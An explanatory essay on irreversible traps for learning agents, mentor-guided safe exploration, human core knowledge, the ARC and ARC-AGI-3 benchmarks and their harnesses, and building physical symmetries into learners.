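A **trap** is a state from which an agent can never recover the reward it has lost. A robot at the bottom of a cliff is in one, and so is a trader who has lost all their capital and can't borrow.

Suppose an agent has two buttons. The green one gives half a point every time. The agent has never pressed the red one, and as far as it knows, the red button either destroys the agent or gives a full point every time. The agent can find out which only by pressing it.

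A persistent explorer presses red with probability 1/(t+1) at step t. The chance that it has not yet pressed red by the end of step T is

(1 − 1/2) × (1 − 1/3) × … × (1 − 1/(T+1)) = 1/2 × 2/3 × … × T/(T+1) = 1/(T+1)

because each numerator cancels the denominator before it. If red is fatal, this is the agent's chance of survival, and it goes to zero. A cautious explorer presses red with probability 1/(t+1)² instead. Its chance of not having pressed red is (T+2)/(2(T+1)), which never falls below 1/2.

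| | Persistent explorer | Cautious explorer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of pressing red at step t | 1/(t+1) | 1/(t+1)² |
| Has not pressed red after 10 steps | 9% | 55% |
| Has not pressed red after 1,000 steps | 0.1% | 50.05% |
| Never presses red | 0% | 50% |

The cautious explorer has an even chance of never pressing the red button, in which case it survives forever if red is fatal but never finds out if red is the better button. The chance is the same in both worlds because the agent sees exactly the same things in each until it first presses red, and so behaves the same way. Under any schedule, its chance of surviving forever in the first world therefore equals its chance of missing the better button forever in the second.

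The problem is worse if one press isn't enough to judge a button. Suppose the red button is harmless but gives no reward until its tenth press. The cautious explorer would press it only about 0.64 times on average in its lifetime, so it would almost certainly never discover the reward. A warning label on the fatal button would solve the agent's problem, but somebody else would already have to know which button is fatal.

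### Curiosity and the cat

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved a much more general version of what happens to the persistent explorer. Their theorem covers "strongly asymptotically optimal" agents, whose expected future reward, in any computable environment, almost certainly approaches the best that any agent could achieve from the same position. This seems a modest aim, since no past mistake counts against the agent, not even falling into a trap.

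Cohen and colleagues proved that if the true environment meets a certain condition, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen to such an agent or become inaccessible. An event is accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a particular course of action would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world normally has the means to destroy itself.

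The proof shows that the agent has to try everything over and over. Suppose it has tried some course of action 1,000 times and then never tries it again. In some computable environment that has behaved exactly like the real one so far, the next try would bring the highest possible reward forever. An agent that must do well in every computable environment therefore has to try again, and the same argument applies after every later try. If each try has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving another 1,000 tries is about 0.004%.

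The theorem assumes that no course of action brings nearly the maximum reward forever, which Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven Assumption. An agent that had found such a course would have nothing better to look for. They also proved a slightly weaker version for "weakly" asymptotically optimal agents, which approach the best available reward only on average. BayesExp and the agent based on Thompson sampling are weakly optimal in this sense, while an agent called Inq can meet the strong standard. According to Cohen and colleagues, all three would explore until they were destroyed or incapacitated even if the assumption did not hold.

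The theorem has no time limit, so an agent could survive for a very long time before its exploration destroyed it. "Incapacitated" also seems too strong a word for some cases. An agent whose surroundings have become safer can no longer destroy itself, but it hasn't necessarily lost any useful ability. The result is still disturbing, because the danger comes from not ruling out any computable world in advance, which was supposed to be the appeal of a universal prior. One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested the idea, but it bothered him that he might be missing out forever. Accepting that possible loss means giving up asymptotic optimality, as most people rightly do.

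AIXI gives it up too, because it explores only while its prior makes exploring look worthwhile. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified Bayesian agent that has two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives nothing before some unknown step and 1 at every step from then on. The agent initially believes there is a 1/2 chance that this action will never give a reward and a 1/4 chance that it does so from the start. Each step's reward counts for 10% less than the one before, and total value is scaled so that the best possible future is worth 1.

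Trying the uncertain action once at the start, and returning to the safe one if it fails, is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45, or about 0.59. Always taking the safe action is worth 0.5, so the agent should explore. If it tries the uncertain action at step 100 and gets no reward, it raises its probability that the action will never give one to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.46, so the agent never tries it again. Cohen and colleagues find such behaviour reasonable, and with a sensible prior it is, but an agent with a dogmatic prior might never explore.

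### Guarantees that assume a second chance

Most mathematical guarantees for learning agents assume that the agents can undo their mistakes. These guarantees usually limit an agent's **regret**, which is the total reward it would have earned by following some reference policy from the start, minus what it actually earned. A "no-regret" agent has an average regret per step that shrinks to zero.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues list the usual forms of the assumption that mistakes are recoverable. Some work assumes that somebody regularly returns the agent to its starting point. Other work assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so there are no traps. Some guarantees compare the agent only with what is still possible from its current state, so an agent that has fallen into a trap counts as a success.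 Cohen and colleagues warn that assuming recoverable mistakes is different from assuming, say, that measurement errors follow a bell curve. If real errors only roughly follow the curve, a method often fails only slightly, but an agent that expects no traps may fail catastrophically in a world that has them.

Plaut and colleagues use what they call the "Heaven or Hell" problem to explain why some assumption is unavoidable. One action leads to high reward forever (say 1) and another leads to low reward forever (say 0), and the agent has no way to know which is which. If it takes the left-hand action with probability q, its expected reward is q if heaven is on the left and 1 − q if heaven is on the right. At least one of these is always 1/2 or less, however intelligent the agent is. This resembles the weaker no-free-lunch result, that every fixed rule does badly somewhere, except that here the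 agent never gets more data that would help.

If mistakes are irreversible, an agent can't safely learn by trial and error which actions to avoid, so it needs another source of knowledge. Some researchers tell the agent in advance exactly which actions are catastrophic. Others give it a starting policy that they know is safe, and reset it from time to time. In the button game, the safe starting policy "always press green" keeps the agent alive, but the agent needs some other source of knowledge to learn about red.

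### Asking someone who knows

That source can be a mentor whom the agent consults while it learns. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent, Mentee, that never explores on its own. It occasionally lets a mentor choose its actions, more often when it expects to learn a lot from watching. They proved that the probability of handing over to the mentor goes to zero, and that Mentee's expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's.

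An approximate version of Mentee was tested on a ten-by-ten grid. Each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap that deducted 30 points per step forever, and the rewards were at least five moves from the start. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee did better than the mentor and better than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It handed control to the mentor in about 7% of steps. The mentor was therefore very useful for avoiding traps, even though it couldn't guide Mentee to the rewards.

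The mentor doesn't make Mentee safe in general. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that when Mentee acts on its own beliefs, it may generalise badly and fall into a trap that the mentor would have avoided. Kosoy (2019) had prevented this by letting an agent take an action in a state only if it had already seen the mentor take it there. That works if there are finitely many states. In the real world, an agent will probably never be in exactly the same state twice, so it would never be allowed to act alone.

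Plaut and colleagues handle worlds with infinitely many states by having the agent compare its situation with past ones. Before acting, the agent finds the most similar past situation in which it asked for help and the mentor chose the action it is now considering. If that situation is similar enough, the agent takes the action, and otherwise it asks for help. They proved that, under standard assumptions, both the agent's average regret relative to the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks for help go to zero, even though there are traps and nobody resets the agent. They believe this may be the first proof that an agent can earn high reward and become self-sufficient in such an environment.

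The upper bound on the number of requests to the mentor grows with the number of steps T roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constant factors, the bound for a million steps is about 32,000 requests when n is 1 and about 530,000 when n is 10. An agent in a complicated world might therefore depend on its mentor for a very long time, though a real agent could need fewer requests than the bound allows.

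Plaut and colleagues write that their agent begins with no prior knowledge. It has no facts about its environment, but it has an inductive bias. The proof assumes that what is safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones, and that the agent can tell how similar two situations are. For example, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray usually carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, a measure of similarity based on size alone would mislead the agent. Plaut and colleagues report that without this assumption no agent can reliably avoid catastrophe, even when the mentor follows a simple policy. The agent learns about particular dangers from the mentor, and the measure of similarity determines how far it can safely apply that knowledge to other situations.

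Cohen and colleagues compare the mentor to parents, who try to arrange their children's surroundings so that a mistake may break an arm but not a neck. By the time children are on their own, they should know which unfamiliar things are too dangerous to try.

### An agent that its environment computes

In the usual framework, a trap can take away an agent's reward but not its ability to compute, because the computing takes place outside the environment. AIXI, for example, can fall into a state where every reward is zero, but it will go on calculating there forever. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) removes this separation by making the agent part of the environment. The environment runs the agent's program, determines how much computing it gets, and can alter or destroy it.

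They define the value of an agent as

V(π₁ … πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ given π₁ … πₜ₋₁) × [γₜ × u(π₁ … πₜ) + V(π₁ … πₜ)], summed over all possible πₜ

Here πₜ is the agent's entire contents at step t, including its program and memory. The environment ρ gives the probability of each possible next version of the agent. The function u scores how well things are going, and γₜ determines how much step t counts. The most intelligent agent is the starting program with the highest value within a length limit, which represents how much code the programmers are willing to write.

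Orseau and Ring's example uses the Game of Life, in which simple rules turn the squares of a grid on and off at each step. The agent starts as a small block of squares. It scores 1 for each step in which a certain pattern inside it, its "heart", remains intact. Moving patterns called gliders may arrive from outside and destroy the heart, so the best starting block is the one whose heart lasts longest on average. A complicated enough block might detect and dodge gliders.

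The same block would behave quite differently under other rules, and under most rules it would probably do nothing useful. So an embedded agent depends on the laws of its environment before it has learned anything, even if it doesn't know them. Whoever picks the starting block needs to know something about the rules or try many blocks, most of which will fail.

No single program can do well everywhere in this framework either. The environment can read the agent's code, so for every agent there is an environment that gives it no reward and every other agent full reward. The choice of program therefore depends on ρ. Orseau and Ring suggest using a universal prior that includes everything people know about the real universe. They admit that "we greatly lack insight into ρ", so nobody can yet work out which program their definition selects.

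## What built-in knowledge do people have, and can a test of new problems control for it?

A newborn baby is in a similar position to the starting block in Orseau and Ring's Game of Life. Its brain evolved, without a designer, from a long line of brains that worked well enough in a world of solid objects, gravity and other animals. People may therefore know some things about this world without having learned them. If so, they are not an example of general problem solving without prior knowledge, and anyone comparing a machine with a person has to consider what knowledge each started with.

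### What babies expect

**Core knowledge** is the early-developing human understanding of objects, agents, number and space. The Harvard psychologist Elizabeth Spelke set out the best-known theory of it in *What Babies Know* (2022). She proposes six separate systems for objects, places, number, geometrical forms, agents (creatures that act to reach a goal) and social beings. In her *Précis of What Babies Know* (2023), she describes the systems as automatic and unconscious, and places them between perception and explicit belief.

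Babies can't say what they expect, so psychologists time how long they look at things. A baby gradually loses interest in a repeated scene and tends to look longer at one that seems new or surprising. In an experiment Spelke and Philip Kellman published in 1983, four-month-olds watched a rod slide back and forth behind a block that hid its middle. The researchers then took the block away and showed either a whole rod or two short rods with a gap between them. Both fitted what the babies had seen, since only the two ends had been visible. The babies looked longer at the two short rods, which suggests they had seen the moving ends as parts of a single object. They showed no preference for the short rods if the rod had stood still behind the block.

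Amanda Woodward applied the method to agents in 1998. Babies watched a hand reach repeatedly for one of two toys, and then she swapped the toys' positions. Six-month-olds looked longer when the hand went to the old place for the other toy than when it went to a new place for the same toy, as if they had expected the person to want the same toy as before. They showed no such difference when a rod did the reaching.

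A long look shows only that a baby noticed a difference, and researchers have to infer why. Four months is also plenty of time to learn from watching things move. When Alan Slater and his colleagues tried the rod and block on newborns in 1990, they got the opposite result: the newborns looked longer at the whole rod, as if they had seen two separate pieces before. Other researchers later got the four-month-olds' result from two-month-olds, and even from newborns, by using displays that were easier to see. Spelke's case also draws on animals, whose early experience researchers can control. For example, newly hatched chicks that have seen only a partly hidden triangle later prefer to approach a complete triangle over a fragmented one.

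Moore and Lewkowicz (2024) object that Spelke treats core knowledge as simply an innate product of evolution and so fails to explain how the systems develop. By contrast, Margolis and Laurence (2024), in *Concepts, Core Knowledge, and the Rationalism-Empiricism Debate*, think six innate systems are too few. Spelke also holds that the systems for agents and social beings don't communicate until a baby is about ten months old, but *Core morality?* (2023) reviews evidence that younger babies already understand social goals.

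This disagreement matters more for building a solver than for testing, since adults have the knowledge whether they were born with it or learned it. If babies learn about objects in a few months just by looking, a machine might do the same with much less built-in knowledge, though it would still need some preference among the hypotheses that fit what it sees.

### Video games without the usual cues

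Adults have learned a great deal beyond whatever they knew as babies. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much such knowledge helps people play a video game. They wrote a game in which a small figure climbs ladders, collects a key and takes it to a door. Spikes and an angry pink creature kill the figure and send it back to the start.

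They then redrew the game in several ways while keeping the layout and the shortest route the same. For each version they recruited 120 people online, none of whom could play more than once. They told players to finish quickly using the arrow keys but didn't tell them the goal.

| Version of the game | Average time in minutes | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Picture turned by 90 degrees, so that things fall sideways | about 3 | more than in the original |
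| Arrow keys reversed | about 3 | more than in the original |
| Ladders that need a zigzag of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects and ladders drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space filled with textures that look like ladders and platforms | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice creams in place of spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Textured space, with every ladder and platform drawn differently | 7.6 | 14.8 |
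| Plain blocks, with decoy blocks all along the platforms | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these visual cues about objects hidden | 20 | 40 |

Nearly everyone who played the original game went to the key before the door. When the key and the door were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first, so people had learned from the pictures what the goal was as well as what to avoid. In the hardest version, players wandered almost at random. So many gave up that Dubey and colleagues raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. Many players said they could finish only by memorising the game.

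Dubey and colleagues concluded that general priors, such as "distinct things are worth exploring" and "things that look alike behave alike", matter more than specific ones about keys and spikes. The completion times support this less firmly than the table suggests, because the researchers removed each general cue from a game that already lacked another cue. Adding decoy blocks raised the average from 4.3 minutes to 7.7, an increase of 3.4 minutes, while plain blocks alone had added 2.5. But the decoys multiplied the time by about 1.8, and the plain blocks by about 2.4. The ranking of these two cues therefore depends on whether you compare added minutes or ratios.

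They also noticed that the priors they ranked as more important appear earlier in childhood. Babies have a primitive notion of objects by about two months and group things by similarity at three to five months, but don't recognise particular objects quickly and accurately until about eighteen months or later. The match is intriguing, but it is based on a short list of priors from a single game.

### The learner that was supposed to know nothing

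The redrawn games might simply have been harder to see. To check this, Dubey and colleagues gave them to a reinforcement learner, a program that learns by trial and error from rewards. They used a smaller game because the full one was too hard for any learner of the time. Two standard methods were still far from solving even this game after 10 million steps, so the researchers chose a method designed to seek out what it couldn't yet predict.

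In the smaller game, people needed about one minute and 3,000 key presses. With unfamiliar pictures, they needed about two minutes and 6,500 key presses. The learner took about 4 million steps with either set of pictures. In further tests, hiding what objects were, where they were, or what the figure could stand on did not significantly change how many steps it needed. But it needed nearly twice as many when things of the same kind looked different.

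Dubey and colleagues attribute the learner's slowdown to its convolutional network, which treats similar-looking patches of a picture alike. The learner had no facts about games, but it had this inductive bias and, like people, slowed down when the game stopped matching it.

Even with every visual cue hidden, people were far ahead of the learner. Twenty minutes of play at 3,000 presses a minute is about 60,000 presses, compared with the learner's 4 million on an easier game. But the game still had ordinary gravity and controls, and the players knew that games have goals and had whatever general learning ability people have. The experiment doesn't show how much each of these advantages contributed.

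It also describes a learner from 2018. The training data of today's large models includes many examples of keys, ladders and doors, and OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its 2026 models, has completed Pokémon FireRed. When a test compares such a model with a person, both start with prior knowledge.

Prior knowledge can also hurt performance. In another of Dubey and colleagues' games, a robot can walk to a princess, which ends the game, or explore empty-looking space that contains hidden rewards. Thirty people went straight to the princess. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

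### Puzzles that assume only core knowledge

If people bring this much to a new problem, a machine that does worse than a person may lack knowledge rather than intelligence. François Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles, with this difficulty in mind. His paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) proposes counting a system's priors against it when measuring its intelligence, and lists the core knowledge that the puzzles assume. He tried to make the puzzles require no other knowledge, including language. Children usually have this core knowledge before they are four, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the yearly competition based on the puzzles.

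Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid in at most two attempts. Since every puzzle has its own rule, remembering the answers to earlier puzzles shouldn't help.

In one public puzzle from Chollet's paper, the rule is to complete a symmetrical pattern. A miniature with single rows of five cells shows which priors this takes:

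| | Row shown | Completed row |
|---|---|---|
| First example | red, blue, green, blank, red | red, blue, green, **blue**, red |
| Second example | yellow, red, blue, blank, yellow | yellow, red, blue, **red**, yellow |
| Test | green, red, blue, red, blank | ? |

Most people would notice that the completed rows read the same in both directions, and answer green. But the rule "copy the colour two cells to the left", which gives blue, fits both examples just as well. To prefer green, a solver has to find mirror symmetry more natural than copying at a distance, which is a prior about geometry. It also needs a prior about objects to see the blank as a hole in a pattern rather than another colour.

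ARC still depends on priors, but it tries to use only those that every person has. This makes it a reasonable way to compare machines with people, but not a test of intelligence in general. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) points out that ARC presupposes human core knowledge, and only part of it. The format also helps the solver. As *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues, each puzzle has one correct answer, and the solver always has to find the simplest rule that combines core-knowledge operations. A developer who knows this can design a program to search for such rules. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations, much as Levin search would with a well-chosen library.

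Chollet could make sure the puzzles required only core knowledge, but he couldn't stop developers from giving their systems more. In 2024, the best competition entry scored 53.5% with a network that continued training on each puzzle's examples. The 2025 competition used a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, and an NVIDIA team won with 24%, partly by training a small model on artificial puzzles.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, argues in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that commercial models have probably benefited from similar training on a much larger scale, by accident or design. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times. The foundation cites Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think as evidence. ARC's files store colours as numbers, and the model wrote of "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" although the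 prompt mentioned neither ARC nor which number stands for which colour. This is good evidence that the model's training included ARC data, but it doesn't show how much of its score came from that data. The foundation also claims that no previously learned knowledge helps with the original puzzles, which is hard to reconcile with its account of models benefiting from training.

### Games that nobody explains

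The foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It consists of simple games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and is not told the goal. At each turn the player presses one of a few keys or clicks on a cell. The games rely on basic geometry, simple physics such as bouncing, and the ideas that objects persist and that some things pursue goals. They contain no letters, numbers or cultural conventions such as green for "go".

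The designers also wanted each game to be new, so they compared games in pairs. A pair failed if one program could solve both games and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. This is a practical version of using program length to measure novelty, but the threshold is lenient. If each solution has 1,000 lines, a joint program of 1,100 lines is only 45% shorter, so the pair passes even though the solutions share most of their code.

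Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them could finish. Its statement that people can solve 100% of the games therefore doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the 25 public games.

The foundation scores each level by dividing the number of moves people take by the number the player takes, then squaring the result. A level that takes twice as many moves as people need earns 25%, and one that takes ten times as many earns 1%. Later levels count for more. A player can therefore have some success and still get a very low score, although such a score does mean that the player learned slowly or got stuck early.

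| Date | Model | Support software | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | ARC Prize's official set-up | Semi-private | 0.50% |
| By July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Semi-private | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own settings | Public | 38.3% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Semi-private | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | Semi-private | 99.9% |

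The foundation doesn't publish the 55 semi-private games, but it uses them to test commercial models over the internet, which creates a small risk of leaks. These games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

### What the support software contributes

A language model needs a **harness** to play a game, which is software that gives it the current screen, sends its moves to the game and determines how much of the earlier play it receives. A harness can also contain knowledge about the problem, as the hand-written task environments of the General Problem Solver did.

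Before the release, the foundation hired researchers to write harnesses while looking at only three public games. With one of these harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a version of a fourth game, up from 0.0% without it. On a fifth game, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. The researchers had evidently built in a strategy that suited the fourth game but not the fifth. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* also lists a "Human Intelligence Harness", which the foundation filled with as much human knowledge as it could. It scored 95.3% on the public games in April 2026, and much of that score must be due to the people who wrote it.

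Other changes to a harness affect only what the model remembers. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) criticized the official harness for discarding the model's private reasoning after every move. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cuts with summaries, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but its criticism is reasonable, since a person who forgot their reasoning after each move would also play badly.

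The foundation now reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter uses the memory features each company designed for its own models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". It also warns against the popular comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the two scores come from different harnesses. With the Standard harness, the score still rose from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7%.

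The memory features contain no facts about the games, so the gap between 62.7% and 99.9% differs from the gain a game-playing strategy would give. It is more like the effect of Newell's change to the river-crossing puzzle, which limited the past positions his program could return to. OpenAI also trains its models to work with these features, so the adapter suits Astra better than the Standard harness does. Neither score measures the model alone, and it is hard to say which is fairer to compare with people, who need no software to remember.

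ARC Prize also tried Astra with PRO-LONG, a harness that let it write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another for fights and a third to model the patrols. Astra therefore produced, while playing, the sort of knowledge that a programmer had to give the General Problem Solver. However, the people who tested the games did not have these coding tools.

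### What a near-perfect score leaves open

Before the launch, the foundation expected that machines would still need more moves than people, even in games they could solve. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This is strong evidence that a model can work out unfamiliar rules and goals from a little experience within a game. Unless OpenAI had prepared Astra for games of this kind, the result also counts against the foundation's suggestion in April that such models need enough knowledge of a domain to reason in it.

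People outside the company can't easily check that. The private games were new, but the format had been public for more than five months, along with 25 examples. A developer who trained on thousands of similar games would have anticipated the kind of problem without seeing any of the private games, and the foundation had already warned about such training.

The score also leaves out most of what Chollet wanted to count against a system. His formula divides by priors and experience together, but ARC-AGI-3 counts only the experience a player gains within each game, so the enormous amount of data in Astra's training doesn't lower its score. The score doesn't include money either. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while the foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished.

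The foundation calls the result a milestone but adds that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It notes that its games are deterministic, with fixed rules and goals, and don't represent the complexity of the real world. Some of the games also have an undo button, and a bad move usually means losing a few turns or restarting, so a reckless explorer risks much less than it would in a world with traps.

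All the ARC-AGI-3 games also suit human priors, because the designers built them around core knowledge and had developers change any that too few people could finish. The hardest version of Dubey and colleagues' game might well have failed that check, since it took people twenty minutes and many gave up. A system with priors like ours can therefore do extremely well on ARC-AGI-3 and still struggle in a world that people would also find hard.

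## What changes when knowledge of physics is built into a learner?

ARC-AGI-3 includes objects and simple physics in its games because people share those priors. An engineer can put the same kind of knowledge into the learner instead. A robot will never work in a world without momentum, so there seems little point in including one among its hypotheses. With built-in physics, a learner has fewer hypotheses to rule out and therefore needs less data. But the built-in physics can also exclude the correct hypothesis before any data arrive.

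### Four bits and a symmetry

Suppose a learner has to find a rule that assigns 0 or 1 to every string of four bits. There are 16 such strings, so there are 2^16, or 65,536, possible rules. After seeing the answers for any 15 strings, the learner still has two possible rules, which differ on the last string, so it has to see all 16.

Now suppose the designer knows that the order of the bits cannot matter. The answer then depends only on how many 1s the string contains. That number ranges from 0 to 4, so 2^5, or 32, rules remain. Five examples identify the right rule if they contain different numbers of 1s, such as 0000, 0001, 0011, 0111 and 1111. The learner can then answer the other 11 strings correctly. For strings of 20 bits, the same assumption cuts the number of examples needed from more than a million to 21.

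A **symmetry** is a change that makes no difference to the relevant facts. Shuffling the bits is a symmetry of these 32 rules, much as rotating a whole experiment is a symmetry of the laws of mechanics.

If the order does matter, the assumption does permanent damage. Suppose the correct answer is always the first bit of the string. A learner restricted to the 32 rules has to give 1000 and 0100 the same answer, so it gets one of them wrong. Even after seeing all 16 answers, it can only choose the commoner answer for each number of 1s:

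| Number of 1s | Strings | Strings that start with 1 | Fewest possible errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **16** | **8** | **5** |

The learner with the assumption gets at least 5 of the 16 wrong no matter how long it trains, while a learner without it would store all the answers and make no errors.

A designer who is fairly confident but not certain of the symmetry can divide half the prior weight evenly among the 32 symmetric rules and the other half evenly among all 65,536. The five examples leave the two halves with equal weight, because any five answers were equally likely under both. For the next string, the symmetric half predicts one answer and the other half gives both answers equal probability, so the learner gives the symmetric answer a probability of 3/4. Each further string that fits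 doubles the odds on symmetry, and after three of them the learner gives the next symmetric answer a probability of 94%. A single contradiction eliminates the symmetric rules, and the learner then predicts as if it had never favoured them.

### A spring that never stops

Conservation of energy can play the same role for a moving object. The energy of a mass on a spring is

H = p²/2m + kq²/2

where q is its distance from the resting position, p its momentum, m its mass and k the stiffness of the spring. A **Hamiltonian network**, named after the mathematician William Rowan Hamilton, learns a function H(q, p) from data and calculates the motion from it:

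dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

The left-hand sides are the rates at which position and momentum change, and the right-hand sides depend on how steeply H rises with each of them. The rate at which H itself changes is then

dH/dt = (∂H/∂q × ∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p × ∂H/∂q) = 0

Whatever function the Hamiltonian network learns, its predicted motion conserves that function, apart from rounding errors. In an ordinary network, small errors can add up until a simulated spring swings wildly or stops for no reason. The Hamiltonian network avoids this.

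But real springs lose energy to friction and stop. If friction removes 5% of the energy in each swing, only 36% is left after 20 swings, while the network predicts swings that never die down. No choice of H can fix this, because friction brings many different starting motions to the same state of rest, and Hamilton's equations never shrink the region that a group of starting states occupies. More data will only help the network find the H with the smallest error, as more strings helped the four-bit learner find its five errors.

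One remedy is to subtract a friction term, c × p, from the equation for momentum and let the network learn c. If there is no friction, the learned value of c should be close to zero.

Another is to use an ordinary network and add a penalty for breaking the law to its training loss, the number that training tries to make small. Suppose the network has to learn only r, the fraction of the energy left after a swing, and all n measurements give 0.95. Training minimises

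n × (r − 0.95)² + λ × (r − 1)²

where λ is the strength of the penalty. The result is r = (0.95n + λ)/(n + λ). With λ = 10, ten measurements give 0.975 and a thousand give 0.9505, so the data gradually overrule the law. However, programmers often average the errors over the measurements instead of adding them up. In that case n drops out, and the same penalty holds r at about 0.995 for ever. A penalty is therefore a soft prior only if its share of the loss shrinks as data accumulate.

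Designers can also build in a symmetry that holds only approximately. *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees* (2026) measures how far a network departs from exact symmetry. For a rotation, it compares the network's output for a rotated input with the result of rotating its output for the original input. The two are identical if the symmetry is exact.

### Does symmetry help when data are plentiful?

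Many researchers expect a built-in symmetry to help only when data are scarce, since a large network could learn it from enough examples. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, using simulated scenes in which three to ten rigid objects fall and collide. They compared a fairly standard transformer with an "equivariant" network, meaning one whose predictions rotate, shift or mirror along with the scene. Each network received the objects' positions at two moments and had to predict them at a third.

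With practically unlimited data, the equivariant network's error was about half the ordinary transformer's at every computing budget from 10^16 to 10^19 operations. According to the fitted curves, the ordinary transformer would need about 13 times as much computing to halve its error. The equivariant network's advantage on these curves shrinks from a factor of 2.3 at the smallest budget to 1.8 at the largest, but this apparent decline is within the margin of error.

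The gap between the ordinary and equivariant transformers widened with less data. It closed when the researchers randomly moved and rotated the training scenes on each pass and trained the ordinary transformer for thousands of passes. This puts the symmetry in the data instead of the network, but somebody still has to know that the symmetry holds. Brehmer and colleagues note that the designers of the protein model AlphaFold 3 also chose an ordinary network and this kind of training.

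Both networks had some physics built in, so the experiment doesn't show how a network without any would do. Both ignored the order in which the parts of the scene arrived, and both moved each object as a rigid whole, which had greatly improved the results in early trials. The compute budgets are also theoretical counts of operations, and two networks with the same count could differ tenfold in training time. The largest budget was about a millionth of what the biggest language models of 2024 used.

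Even the rotational symmetry needed care, because gravity pulls in one direction. A ball at rest in mid-air looks the same from every side, so an equivariant network without the direction of gravity as an input would have to predict that the ball stays there. The researchers therefore included that direction in the scene, so that it rotated with everything else.

A correct symmetry can also hurt performance. *Amortised adaptive importance sampling* (2026) describes a program that learns to draw samples from difficult probability distributions. Building in a symmetry of scale helped the program with altered distributions but made it somewhat worse on the family used in training, probably because the version without the symmetry had learned which sizes were typical of that family.

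### Objects, supplied or discovered

A designer can also build in the idea that the world consists of objects, which is part of infants' core knowledge. Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues (2022) did this with a network called PLATO in *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology*. PLATO stores a short code for each object in a video and predicts the next set of codes from the objects' histories and interactions.

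The researchers tested the network as psychologists test babies. In one video, a ball rolls behind a pillar, reappears, crosses a gap and rolls behind a second pillar. In the impossible version, it comes out from behind the second pillar without crossing the gap. The network passes if its total prediction error, a measure of surprise, is larger for the impossible videos. The researchers made these by cutting up possible videos and rejoining the pieces. Both kinds contained the same frames and the same pairs of neighbouring frames, so a network couldn't pass by spotting one odd frame or a sudden jump.

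PLATO passed the tests for all five concepts, including solidity and the persistence of hidden objects. Similar networks that used a single code for the whole scene did no better than chance, although one of them had about four million more parameters in the part that made predictions. PLATO could learn the concepts from 28 hours of video.

But the researchers also supplied the outline of every object and matched the outlines from one frame to the next, which is much of what a baby has to work out. Google DeepMind (2022), the researchers' employer, cautioned that the videos were too limited and artificial to compare directly with infants' experience.

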